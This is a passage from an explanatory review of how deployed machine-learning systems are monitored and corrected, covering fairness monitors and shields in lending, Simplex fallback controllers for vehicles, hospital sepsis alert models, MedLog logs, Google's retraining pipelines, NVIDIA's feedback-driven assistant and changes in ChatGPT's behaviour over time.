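The monitor may also lack information about the system. Henzinger and colleagues simulated a bank with 171 internal states, such as combinations of credit score and repayment, and gave the monitor only each applicant's group and the bank's decision. Successive observations can then depend on one another, so the monitor needs an upper limit on the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering. They used a cautious limit of about 170,000 steps. After 700 million steps the estimate had nearly settled, but the interval still included every possible gap. They calculated that reducing the margin to ten points would take about a trillion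 observations.

A more accurate bound on the mixing time narrows the interval. In a smaller example, replacing a conservative bound of 205 steps with an accurate one of 7.5 makes the interval about a fifth as wide with the same data.

### Small groups

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% takes about 316 labelled cases, as calculated earlier. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, the bank has to wait for

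316 / 0.02 = 15,800

labelled cases in total. At 1,000 outcomes a month, that takes almost 16 months. If the standard covers only creditworthy members of the group, and 60% of them are creditworthy, the total rises to about 26,300.

Measuring a gap precisely takes even more data. With the pairing method, a margin of two points takes about 18,400 pairs, which means 920,000 applicants if one group is 2% of the total. Most applicants from the large group are never paired, so their data is wasted. An older method computes a separate interval for each group and adds the two margins. Henzinger and colleagues introduced pairing as an improvement on this method, and it is slightly more precise when the groups are the same size. With a 2% group, however, the older method would need only about 360,000 applicants.

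The operator can reduce early false alarms by starting from a prior estimate, which is an option in Baumeister and colleagues' tool. Suppose the bank expects to approve 60% of a group and gives this expectation the weight of 20 applicants. If it approves only one of the first four, a standard formula gives an estimated approval rate of (12 + 1)/24, or 54%, instead of 25%. But a real gap also takes longer to detect, especially in the smallest groups.

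### When nobody records the group

The bank usually knows an applicant's sex, but it may not know their ethnicity or religion, because applicants can decline to answer and the law may restrict what the bank can ask. American lenders are generally not allowed to ask about race outside mortgage lending.

The bank could guess each person's group from names or addresses, but wrong guesses make gaps look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have approval rates of 70% and 60%, and the guesses are right for 85% of each. The measured rates are then 68.5% and 61.5%, so a gap of ten points looks like seven. If the bank knows how often its guesses are wrong, it can divide the measured gap by 0.7 to recover the true one, but it needs about twice as many cases for the same precision. The correction also fails if wrong guesses are related to the decisions, for instance if people whose names mislead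 the software are more likely to get loans.

For a small group, guessing is nearly useless. If the group is 2% of applicants and the guesses are again 85% accurate, only about a tenth of the people the software assigns to the group belong there, so a gap of ten points looks like one point.

A more reliable method is to ask a random sample of applicants and keep their answers away from the people and programs that make decisions. Sampling protects privacy better than a full record, but it makes the small-group problem worse. Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that fairness monitoring often relies on sensitive data, and plan to add formal privacy guarantees to their tool.

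### Fairness shields

A *fairness shield* is a program that can overrule individual decisions to keep a system within its fairness limit. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents shields that do this at the lowest expected cost. For each decision, the shield receives the applicant's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of overruling it.

Suppose the approval rates for men and women may differ by at most ten percentage points after 100 applicants. After 99, the bank has approved 25 of 50 men and 19 of 49 women. The last applicant is a woman, and the model recommends refusal. If the bank refused her, the women's approval rate would be 38% and the gap 12 points. The shield approves her, which brings the rate to 40% and the gap to ten points.

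To prepare for earlier decisions, the software works backwards from the end of the period:

1. It lists every possible final count of men and women seen and approved. A count within the limit costs nothing, and any other count has infinite cost.
2. For each earlier count and each possible next applicant, it compares following the recommendation with overruling it, including the expected cost of everything that comes afterwards.
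3. It stores the cheaper choice in a table, which the shield looks up during use.

Equal approval rates depend on only four counts, so computing the table for 100 applicants takes about a second. The calculation needs a forecast of future applicants and recommendations. If the forecast is wrong, the shield may overrule more decisions than necessary, but it still meets the limit at the end of every period.

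Cano and colleagues tested shields on four standard datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, with models from five training methods. No run with a shield broke the limits on approval rates or equal opportunity, whereas 44% of runs without one broke the first limit and 65% broke the second.

The 44% partly reflects chance. If an impartial system decides on 50 men and 50 women and approves each with 50% probability, the gap between their approval rates exceeds ten percentage points in about 27% of runs. A shield corrects these chance gaps along with real bias. A bank that wanted to correct only bias would need a longer record of decisions.

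The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the fairness standard. With a limit of ten points, shields for equal approval rates lowered accuracy by less than 9% in every test and usually by less than 4%. Shields for equal opportunity lowered it much more, by 52% to 54% on German credit data with gender as the protected attribute. They also assume that the correct answer for each applicant becomes known soon after the decision, which isn't true of loans.

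Small groups also cause problems for shields. Suppose 99 men and no women have applied, and the last applicant might be a woman. If she is, the decision on her application will make the women's approval rate either 0% or 100%. To guarantee that the men's and women's rates differ by at most ten percentage points, the shield must already have approved at most 10% of the men or at least 90%. It can therefore distort the decisions on the 99 men even if the last applicant is also a man.

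Meeting the limit in each period doesn't guarantee that the bank meets it overall. If the bank refuses one woman and 49 men in the first quarter, then approves 49 women and one man in the second, the gap in each quarter is zero. Over both quarters, it has approved 98% of women and 2% of men. Cano and colleagues therefore tested three designs over ten periods of 50 applicants:

| Design | Runs within the limit on approval rates | Runs within the limit on equal opportunity |
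|---|---|---|
| Reuse the same shield every period | 96% | 100% |
| Keep each group's rate within a fixed band | 83% | 56% |
| Recompute the shield from the full record each period | 100% | 100% |

The second design's proof applies only to periods with enough applicants from both groups. In other periods, the shield stops intervening. In the equal-opportunity tests, only 4% of runs met the proof's condition. The third design's proof covered about half of those runs, although all of them stayed within the limit.

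A long record also makes corrections slow. If the bank has approved 600 of 1,000 women and wants to raise the rate to 65%, it must approve the next 143 women in a row, including about 57 it would normally refuse. Two people with identical finances could get different answers because one is a man, or because one applied a month later. Laws against discrimination often forbid treating individuals this way, even if it makes the totals more equal. Cano and colleagues suggest that where experts make the decisions, a shield could instead adjust the recommendations they receive.

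### Restoring one standard can break another

Suppose 80% of male applicants and 60% of female applicants would repay. The bank has equal error rates: it approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, whatever their sex. These are the results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80% | 60% |
| Approved | 76% | 62% |
| Borrowers who default | 5.3% | 12.9% |

The approval rate in each group is

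(share who would repay × 90%) + (share who wouldn't × 20%).

If the error rates are equal, the gap in approval rates is therefore the 20-point difference in repayment rates multiplied by the difference between the approval rates for good and bad applicants (90% and 20%), or 20 × 0.7 = 14 points. The gap disappears only if both groups repay equally often or if the bank approves good and bad applicants at the same rate, which would make its model useless for telling them apart.

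A managing system that detects and removes the 14-point gap must therefore make the error rates unequal. It can still preserve equal opportunity, which requires only one of those rates to be equal. To raise women's approval rate to 76% while approving 90% of creditworthy women, the bank would have to approve 55% of the women who would default. About 29% of its female borrowers would then default, which harms them as well as the bank.

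The models in the shield experiments show the same conflict. On a dataset of incomes, ordinary training produced a gap of 16.5 points between men and women in the share predicted to have a high income, and one of 9.6 points in equal opportunity. A training method that penalises the first gap cut it to 0.2 points but widened the second to 32.8. The conflict didn't arise when the same method targeted race in the same dataset. The first gap shrank from 10.9 to 5.4 points and the second from 6.1 to 4.0.

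An automatic correction thus needs a list of standards it must not break, and someone has to decide which standard takes priority. If two programs each enforce a different standard, they may keep undoing each other's changes, like the competing loops described earlier.

### Simplex and the safe fallback

For physical systems, engineers often keep a simple controller in reserve. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this design, called *Simplex*, in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software without endangering the system. It has three parts:

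- an advanced controller, such as a neural network, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify;
- a baseline controller, which performs less well but is simple enough to verify;
- a monitor, which transfers control to the baseline before the advanced controller can cause a breach.

The guarantee covers the whole system, however badly the advanced controller behaves. Engineers first have to prove that there is a set of *recoverable* states from which the baseline always keeps the system safe. They then have to prove that the monitor switches early enough for the system to still be in that set when the baseline takes effect, even if the advanced controller does the worst possible thing until then.

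Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and the baseline controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The braking distance is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond. In those 0.3 seconds, the advanced controller might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The car would travel 6.1 metres, reach 20.9 metres per second and need another 43.7 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the baseline controller when the obstacle is about 50 metres away. If it waited until 40 metres, the car could hit the obstacle at nearly 10 metres per second.

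This caution causes false takeovers. The advanced controller might have been about to brake at 45 metres, but the monitor cannot rely on that. Engineers also need a rule for handing control back. If the monitor returned control at 51 metres, the two controllers might alternate rapidly, so the monitor usually waits for a larger margin.

The bank can copy this design only in part. It can hand decisions to a simple rule based on documented salary, but it can't prove that borrowers approved under that rule will repay. It can prove limits on its own actions, for example that total lending will never exceed a set amount.

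### When the monitor relies on a camera

The proof for the car assumes that the monitor has an accurate distance to the obstacle. If a neural network estimates that distance from camera images and misses a pedestrian, the monitor detects no obstacle and leaves the advanced controller in control of the car. The calculation can include a bound on ordinary measurement error, such as two metres, but that bound does not cover a missed pedestrian.

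The system therefore also needs a monitor for its perception. A survey of robot perception cited by Naveed and colleagues groups such monitors by the evidence they use: past experience, inconsistencies in the network's output, or the network's uncertainty. A car might slow down when it reaches a junction where its camera has often failed, when a pedestrian vanishes from one image to the next, or when the network gives every possible object a low probability.

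The detectors that Nguyen and colleagues compared often raised alarms over harmless changes and missed some harmful ones, which suggests caution about letting such alarms trigger a fallback directly. The detectors also used 128 cases at a time, whereas a car has to react within a fraction of a second.

Even a much better monitor could take over too often. At ten checks a second, a car makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check means 36 false takeovers an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one false takeover in 28,000 hours if the errors were independent. They usually aren't, because low sun that causes an error in one camera image will still be there in the next. A car moving at 20 metres per second also travels four metres while the monitor waits for two more checks. False takeovers can be dangerous too, since a car that brakes hard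 for no reason may be hit from behind.

### Subsystems that justify their outputs

A system can detect a perception error by comparing one subsystem's output with what the other subsystems report. Gilpin (2020), in *System-wide Monitoring Architectures with Explanations*, proposes wrapping each subsystem in a "reasonableness" monitor, which checks its output against rules and commonsense facts. The subsystems form overlapping committees, and each must give its committees reasons that support its decisions. Another program combines these reasons into a tree of arguments, which engineers can use to trace the reasons for a decision and ask what would have changed it.

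Suppose a car's camera identifies an object as a mailbox, while its laser sensor shows the object crossing the road. Each output may look normal alone, but together they contradict the fact that mailboxes don't move. The program would favour the explanation that the camera is wrong, and conclude that the car should brake. At the bank, a forecast income of 30,000 and forecast spending of 60,000 would also need an explanation, such as savings or a faulty payroll feed.

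This method needs no labels and can find faults that appear only when components interact, which are Lawrence's main concern. It is weaker when the subsystems share an error, for example when fog affects both sensors. It can also reject a true but unusual case that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

Gilpin used the method to find wrong labels in data from semi-autonomous vehicles and to resolve contradictions in simulated driving scenarios. She notes that such monitors are hard to evaluate, and argues for tasks that a person and a machine can complete together only if the machine explains itself. Such tests would measure whether the explanations help people, but a manufacturer would also need to know how many faults the committees miss and how often they stop the car unnecessarily.

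### Does measurement displace what matters?

Critics of numerical standards argue that an organisation that monitors a number starts to manage the number instead of the problem. A bank could equalise approval rates by refusing everyone, and Cano and colleagues point out that a shield which always refuses satisfies their fairness limits. Group averages are also weak evidence of how individuals are treated. A bank could treat men and women equally on average while treating disabled women badly.

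The quantity that is easiest to measure may not show whether a system is fair. Baumeister and colleagues used their tool on Google Play's content decisions for December 2025, which Google must report to an EU database. Software made over 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month, but the share for German often fell below 80% and approached 100% at weekends. This may indicate uneven staffing, but it doesn't show which users received worse decisions, because the monitor counts automated decisions rather than wrong ones.

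Defenders of monitoring reply that an organisation without numbers can neglect a group for years without noticing. The German weekend pattern, for example, gives a regulator a specific question that an audit of a few hundred decisions could answer. This reply is convincing when an alarm leads a person to investigate, but much less so for a shield, which changes decisions until the number is acceptable and so removes the signal that would have prompted an investigation. A bank that uses a shield should therefore also monitor the model's original recommendations and how often the shield overrules them.

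## Deployed systems followed over time

Hospitals and companies that run machine-learning models daily have published some records of how the models behaved over months or years. Few kept an uncorrected system for comparison, so the records are better evidence on whether monitoring detected problems than on whether corrections helped.

### A sepsis alert in American hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company whose software manages patient records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

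Independent tests were disappointing. According to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2021 validation found that the model caught only 33% of cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Results also varied between hospitals, with *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reporting AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

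The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. The nurses were in effect the monitor. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but notes that even accurate alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed hospital. More than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave went on to intensive care or died, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. The number of alerts alone doesn't show whether a hospital needs a better model or, if the alerts are accurate, more nurses or fewer alerts per patient.

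Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. When these hospitals switched, they left the first version running silently, so both versions scored the same patients, a comparison that few studies of an update have.

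The new version did better on every measure at every site. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the limit set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, up from 7% to 14%. The sites still differed a great deal:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
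| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert, to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The third row shows why one hospital can't copy another's alert limit. A limit of 37, which suits Emory, would miss many more cases in Michigan. The last row covers patients who already had sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The study left them out because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught from 60% to between 42% and 54%.

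The comparison may also favour the new version slightly, because only its alerts reached the staff. A patient counts as having sepsis only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. Prompt treatment can also bias the comparison the other way by making a correct alert look false, as described earlier. Wong and colleagues repeated the test using only scores from before the staff first appeared to suspect an infection, and the new version still predicted sepsis better. The study measured prediction, not survival, so it doesn't establish that patients did better after the update.

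Alerts remained a burden. The model updates its scores every 15 minutes, and staff would have to respond to 24 to 69 high scores to find one that came within four hours of sepsis. Hospitals were also slow to move to the second version. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Faults that appear in the logs

To check a model in use, a hospital needs a record of what the model received and what it predicted. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard format for such records. Each time someone uses a model, the software stores the model's version, the inputs, the output and, if possible, what happened to the patient. These records resemble the stored streams in Lawrence's design, but a hospital can add MedLog without rebuilding its software. The researchers tried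 MedLog on four systems, for between 89 and 289 days.

BEACON warns staff in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, that a patient's circulation or breathing may fail. Staff had complained about alarms just after admission. In the log of 212 patients, 16.5% of all alarms came in a patient's first hour, and patients who stayed stable set off about as many of these early alarms as patients who later deteriorated. The hospital stopped passing the early alarms on to staff. This was reasonable because doctors are at the bedside in the first hour anyway, but the hospital would need to compare patients' care with and without the new rule to learn whether it helped.

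Noori and colleagues also found a fault that bedside staff had not noticed. BEACON uses a blood test for lactate, which doctors order when they worry about a patient's circulation. As the latest test result grew older, from under two hours to over 22 hours, the predicted risk fell from 18% to 1%, even for patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. The model had apparently learned to associate the lack of a recent test with low risk. BEACON's developers had looked for this problem before release and found only a minor effect, but their analysis excluded the times when measurements were missing, which is when the problem occurs.

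The alarms may also affect whether doctors order tests. In the four hours after an alarm, doctors ordered a lactate test 74% of the time, compared with 60% at other times. An alarm could lead to a test that keeps the predicted risk high. The log isn't enough to establish this, because the doctors may have been responding to the same deterioration that triggered the alarm.

The Bern log also includes a probable false alarm about fairness. The researchers compared the model's AUROC for men and women in successive 18-day periods and tracked the gap with a CUSUM chart. The chart rose to 0.231, just above its limit of 0.225, and then fell. Only 64 of the patients were women, or about ten per period, and Noori and colleagues attribute the alarm to these small numbers. Over the whole study, the gap was much smaller than the spike, with an AUROC for circulatory failure of 0.81 for women and 0.87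 for men.

A much larger log, from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, covers 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss their appointments. The model predicted that 31.7% of evening patients would be absent, but 58.5% were. Evening appointments were only 0.07% of the total, so this gap would not have shown up in an overall error rate. During severe weather, missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points and the AUROC, normally 0.646, fell by up to 0.084. Retraining is a poor response to a storm, since the weather will have changed before the new model is ready. The clinics would do better to rely less on the predictions on those days.

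### How long detection took and what updates achieved

Few published cases include both the date of a change and the date of the alarm. Noori and colleagues describe one at Clalit Health Services in Israel, which uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients need a nurse's attention. In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new kit for measuring the enzyme LDH. Its monitor, which checked the distribution of each input, raised an alarm about three months later, in mid-2023. The measurements had changed but the patients' health had not, so this was closer to a data fault than to real drift. The change was gradual, probably because the model uses each patient's most recent result and many patients had not yet had a new test.

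The alarm was correct, but the change it detected had little effect on most patients' risk scores. In a simulation with no correction, nearly 10% of patients had scores that were off by more than 0.1 percentage points after 18 months, and about 1% had scores that were off by more than a full point. The simulation did not measure whether nurses made wrong decisions as a result. Noori and colleagues point out that the same change in a more important input could have mattered more. A monitor that treats all inputs alike will raise the same alarm in both cases, so someone has to estimate the effect on the predictions before choosing a response.

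*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* estimates how much regular retraining helps by replaying real data from 2018 to 2023. A model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. Without retraining, its average AUROC over the six years was 0.875. Retraining every six months raised this to 0.893, and retraining every three months brought no further benefit (0.892).

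The same replay shows how the choice of measure can hide a deviation. The old model's AUROC was higher in the later years than on its training data, where it was 0.860. But its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly between 2020 and 2022. A monitor of AUROC would have raised no alarm because the model still ranked patients well, but the hospital would have planned for the wrong number of beds.

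### Retraining at Google

The largest observational study of retraining comes from Google. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3,000 *pipelines*, which are programs that collect data, train a model and release it to a product. The pipelines supported advertising, maps, video recommendations and other services, and trained more than 450,000 models over about four months. Most trained about one model a day, the average was seven, and about 1% trained more than 100 a day.

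Most of those models never reached users. Xin and colleagues say in one place that one model in four was released and in another that about 80% were not. The first figure seems to be an average across pipelines and the second a share of all models, which gives more weight to pipelines that produced more models.

A pipeline may hold back a model because the model fails a check, is no better than the current one, or would exceed the product's limit on how often models can change. About half the pipelines had automatic checks that could block a release. Xin and colleagues looked for a general explanation of why so many models stayed unused but didn't find one. The data and the programmers' code had each changed about as much before a model was released as before one was held back.

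One reason may be that many teams train several models at once on the same data to compare them. In 57% of cases, two models trained one after the other shared more than three quarters of their data, which Xin and colleagues attribute largely to such comparisons. If a team trains four models and releases the best, the other three were candidates in a comparison rather than failed corrections. A bank therefore can't use the study to estimate how often an acceptance test stops a harmful update. The study also has no figures on the models' accuracy in use, so it is evidence that frequent retraining is practical on a large scale, but not that it improved the products.

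Even on cautious assumptions, the unused models accounted for at least 30% of the computing. Xin and colleagues trained another model to predict, before a model was trained, whether it would go unused. On past data, Google could have used these predictions to avoid half of the wasted computing without losing any release.

### A MAPE loop at NVIDIA

Companies usually report on their own systems. LinkedIn has described its monitor, AlerTiger, and Amazon tested the retraining policy for its monitoring service on simulated drift, as described earlier. NVIDIA's account is useful because it follows one deployed system through all four steps of the MAPE loop and gives the number of user complaints traced to each of the two components the company repaired.

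*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that answers employees' questions about topics such as holidays, computer problems and company policy. More than 30,000 people have access to it, and about 800 use it each week. A language model called the router sends each question to one of seven specialised parts of the system. Another step rewrites the question so that a search finds the right documents.

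1. Monitor. In three months, users gave 729 answers a thumbs-up and 495 a thumbs-down. At about 2,000 questions a week, that is a rating for roughly one question in twenty.
2. Analyse. The researchers traced 26 of the 495 complaints to the router. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the part that handles public holidays. They checked 250 complaints by hand for faulty rewriting, and estimated that it caused about 16 of the 495.
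3. Plan. They decided to replace the large language model in both steps with one about a tenth of its size, trained on corrected examples.
4. Execute. They tested the replacements and recommend releasing such changes to a few users first, with a way to return to the old version.

The results were as follows:

| Step | Complaints traced to it | Accuracy before and after | Seconds before and after |
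|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 26 | 96%, 96% | 0.26, 0.08 |
| Rewriting | about 16 | 73.8%, 77.5% | 1.9, 1.1 |
| All other causes | 453 | no result given | no result given |

The repairs made the system cheaper and a little faster, but the evidence that they made it more accurate is weak. The smaller model matched the old router's accuracy at a lower cost. The test questions came from a collection of 729 original examples, apparently the answers with a thumbs-up, and 32 corrected mistakes, so the old router had already handled about 96% of the collection correctly. The smaller model also answered the Canadian question correctly, but the paper doesn't report an overall fall in routing errors.

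The rewriting step improved by 3.7 percentage points on about 500 artificial questions. A language model had generated both these and the training questions from only four real mistakes. The test therefore measures how well the new model learned this kind of question, and employees may ask different ones. Even if the repairs had removed every error in both steps, more than nine out of ten complaints would have remained. The time saved, about one second, is also small compared with the 12 seconds an answer takes.

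Shukla and colleagues used a language model to find questions that the router had sent to the wrong place, and report that it detected errors "at a rate of 77%". That figure appears to be a mistake. Of the 140 questions the model flagged, 32 (23%) were real errors and the other 77% were false alarms. If the system had retrained itself on all 140 flags without a human check, most of its new examples would have taught it to make mistakes.

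User feedback is an imperfect label because users can be wrong. In Noori and colleagues' project in Vietnam, doctors rated alerts from a model that predicts when tetanus patients will get worse. They dismissed or doubted five alerts about one patient in the six hours before the patient reached the most severe stage. Training a system on those ratings would have taught it to ignore early warnings.

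### Did ChatGPT get worse?

A company that rents a language model depends on the provider's updates. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and medical exam questions. In the result that attracted the most attention, GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task.

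Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Critics replied that the study had mistaken a change in behavior for a loss of ability, and gave code formatting as an example. If the newer version puts marks around its code so that it displays neatly on a web page, a test that runs the whole answer as a program will fail, even though the code itself may be as good as before.

The fall in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers may also partly reflect a tendency to give the same answer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou report that GPT-4 had become less likely to work through a problem step by step when asked to, and that this explains some of the fall. A model that skips those steps may give its usual answer whatever the number is. If half the numbers in a test are prime, a model that always answers "not prime" scores 50%, even if it could do the arithmetic.

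The right correction depends on what changed. If the model has lost an ability, the company should return to the earlier version or switch to another provider. If only the formatting has changed, a few lines of code can remove the marks, whereas switching models would cost money and might introduce new problems. To tell the two apart, the company can score each answer both before and after removing the formatting. It can also ask the same questions with differently worded instructions.

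Even if the critics are right, the extra marks will break a company's software if it runs the model's code automatically, whether or not the model's ability has declined. Chen, Zaharia and Zou's results are therefore a good argument for continuous monitoring, though they are weaker evidence of a decline in ability.

Comparing a model's results on two dates also can't show whether it changed suddenly, gradually or only for a few days. *ChatLog* (2023) addresses this by recording ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 standard tests every month, and to some of them every day. An operator with daily records can date a change more precisely and check whether it coincides with a provider's update or with a change in the operator's own software.

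A deployed model's answers can vary even without an update. At a hospital in San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged the answers of a language model that reads patients' notes and fills in reports on sepsis care. When the system ran the same question about the same patient several times, pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but 86.4% of the time for questions about whether an infection had occurred. A monitor that runs each question once could wrongly flag this variation as a change in the model. Agreement is easy to measure because it needs no labels, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since a model can repeat a wrong answer.

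### The missing comparison

Measured performance often improves after a correction even if the correction had no effect. Suppose a bank checks 300 labelled cases a month, its model's true error rate is always 10%, and it retrains the model whenever the measured rate exceeds 13%. Chance alone will push the measured rate over that limit roughly once every two years. The bank then retrains, and the next month's rate is back to about 10%, as it would have been without retraining. Comparing the month before the retraining with the month after would make the new model look much better than the old one.

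Comparing patients or customers who received different treatment can mislead too. The intensive care review describes a study of TREWS, another sepsis alert, covering more than 590,000 hospital visits. When doctors responded to an alert within three hours, the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. The review cites this as evidence that the alert helps. But doctors may respond late because a ward is overcrowded or a patient has several illnesses with confusing symptoms, and such patients are more likely to die anyway. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they recorded.

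The systems in published studies are also unlikely to be typical. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA, the American medical regulator, have a plan for monitoring after release. Hospitals that keep detailed logs are probably more careful in other ways too. Companies have little reason to publish a correction that failed, and papers such as NVIDIA's advertise the company's tools for building these systems. If 100 companies tried a useless correction and each tested it at the usual 5% level, two or three would find a significant improvement by chance, and those companies would be the most likely to publish.

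The records a system produces as it works may not measure its quality at all. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines the conditions under which such data can support claims about how well a system performs. When the claim is about a correction, one condition is a comparison group that didn't receive it. The hospitals that kept Epic's old model running silently had such a comparison for predictions. To measure an update's effect on people, an operator could release it to a random half of its wards or branches first and compare outcomes before releasing it to the rest. Many companies already release updates in stages to limit the damage from a bad one, so choosing the first group at random would add little to the cost.

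## What practitioners and reviews of the literature report

Few operators publish records as detailed as those from the hospitals that use Epic's sepsis model. Interviews, workshops and reviews of the literature cover many more systems in less detail. They show what practitioners monitor and what they find difficult, but not whether monitoring works.

### What people monitor

For their 2025 review, Naveed and colleagues searched six databases, found 9,147 results and kept 136 sources. One hundred are formal publications (journal, conference and workshop papers) and 36 are informal, such as preprints, company websites, tool documentation and blogs. The table shows, for each purpose, how many sources the review lists under at least one technique. A source can be counted in several rows.

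| What the source monitors | All 136 | Formal (100) | Informal (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | 73 | 44 | 29 |
| Model performance | 54 | 32 | 22 |
| Safety | 21 | 19 | 2 |
| Concept drift | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Fairness | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Privacy | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Business results | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table supports the review's finding that the responsible use of machine learning gets far less attention than performance and drift. The tools for it are also less mature. The count for safety is fairly high, but many of those papers are about physical machines such as robots and vehicles, so it is weak evidence of how much attention the safety of loan systems or chatbots gets.

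A low count in the table doesn't always mean that a topic has been neglected. Naveed and colleagues point out that engineers usually build in privacy protection when they design a system, which leaves less to monitor later. Input drift is also much easier to measure than most kinds of fairness, which can't be measured without labels. And because the table counts publications, a tool with thousands of customers gets the same weight as an unused prototype.

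Formal and informal sources differ in emphasis. About 80% of the informal sources cover input drift, compared with 44% of the formal ones. Informal sources also mention the shortage of labels nearly three times as often, while academic papers often assume that labels are available. Academics more often propose general frameworks, while companies more often offer finished tools. Companies also seem less open about weaknesses, since nearly 70% of the informal sources mention no limitations, compared with 32% of the formal ones. However, the informal sources only roughly represent industry, because about a third of them are research preprints.

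### How common automatic monitoring and correction are

None of these studies measures what share of deployed systems have a monitor or what share correct themselves. The 2025 review doesn't count fully automatic approaches. Eleven of its sources list automation as a benefit, and 13 list manual effort as a limitation, such as having an engineer choose the alarm limits or an expert label data. Only one source lists how often a system is retrained and how often it is returned to an earlier version as things to track. The review excluded papers about adapting a system after a problem, so it can't show how common automatic correction is.

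*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) covers only sources with a link to practice, such as a tool that practitioners built or used. It includes 94 sources, of which 37 are academic and 57 informal. Unlike the 2025 review, it covers generative AI, which features in 50 of the sources. Largely the same team wrote both reviews, so neither is an independent check on the other.

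The 2026 review divides monitoring into six stages:

1. Define what to measure, what to compare it with and where to set the limits.
2. Observe the system by collecting data from it.
3. Detect problems in those data.
4. Notify someone.
5. Analyse the cause.
6. Respond, for instance by retraining the model or repairing the data.

Software handles most of stages 2 to 4, while people still do much of the work in the other three. At the bank, a program might detect overnight that forecast incomes have risen and send a message, but an engineer would have chosen the limit and would have to find the cause and decide what to do.

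None of the 94 sources covers a whole production system, from preparing the data to using the results. Most focus on the model and its outputs. A monitor of this kind could show the bank that its default predictor was behaving differently without identifying a new income forecast as the cause. Lawrence designed AutoAI to solve this problem, and the review suggests that it remains unsolved in practice.

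The review also shows that little evidence supports the available tools. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and only nine report one in live use. This is partly because 39 of the 94 sources are tool websites, where companies have little reason to publish careful tests. The pattern is similar in the 2025 review, which covers a more academic collection. Only 18 of its 136 sources are classed as industrial evaluations or studies of practitioners.

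### Alert fatigue and routine retraining

In *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, first released in 2020, Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence reviewed practitioners' published accounts of deployments. They found problems at every stage, from collecting data to monitoring and updating the released model. The survey shows the range of problems, but it can't show how often each one occurs, because companies choose which deployments to write about.

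Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning*. Some described *alert fatigue*, in which people receive so many false or unimportant alarms that they start to ignore them all. The engineers also commonly retrained their models at regular intervals, from hours to months, without waiting for evidence of drift.

Experiments by Mahadevan and Mathioudakis suggest that routine retraining is a reasonable response to unreliable alarms. But models retrained on a schedule still need monitoring, because a retraining may happen the day after a data fault and use the faulty data.

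Alert fatigue gets little attention in the literature, though it can easily make a monitor useless. Only one of the 136 sources in the 2025 review lists preventing it as a goal. Alert fatigue arises partly because large systems run so many tests. Naveed and colleagues also blame generic monitors that ignore what is happening around the system. For example, if the bank starts advertising to recent graduates, a monitor without that information will report every week that applicants have become younger.

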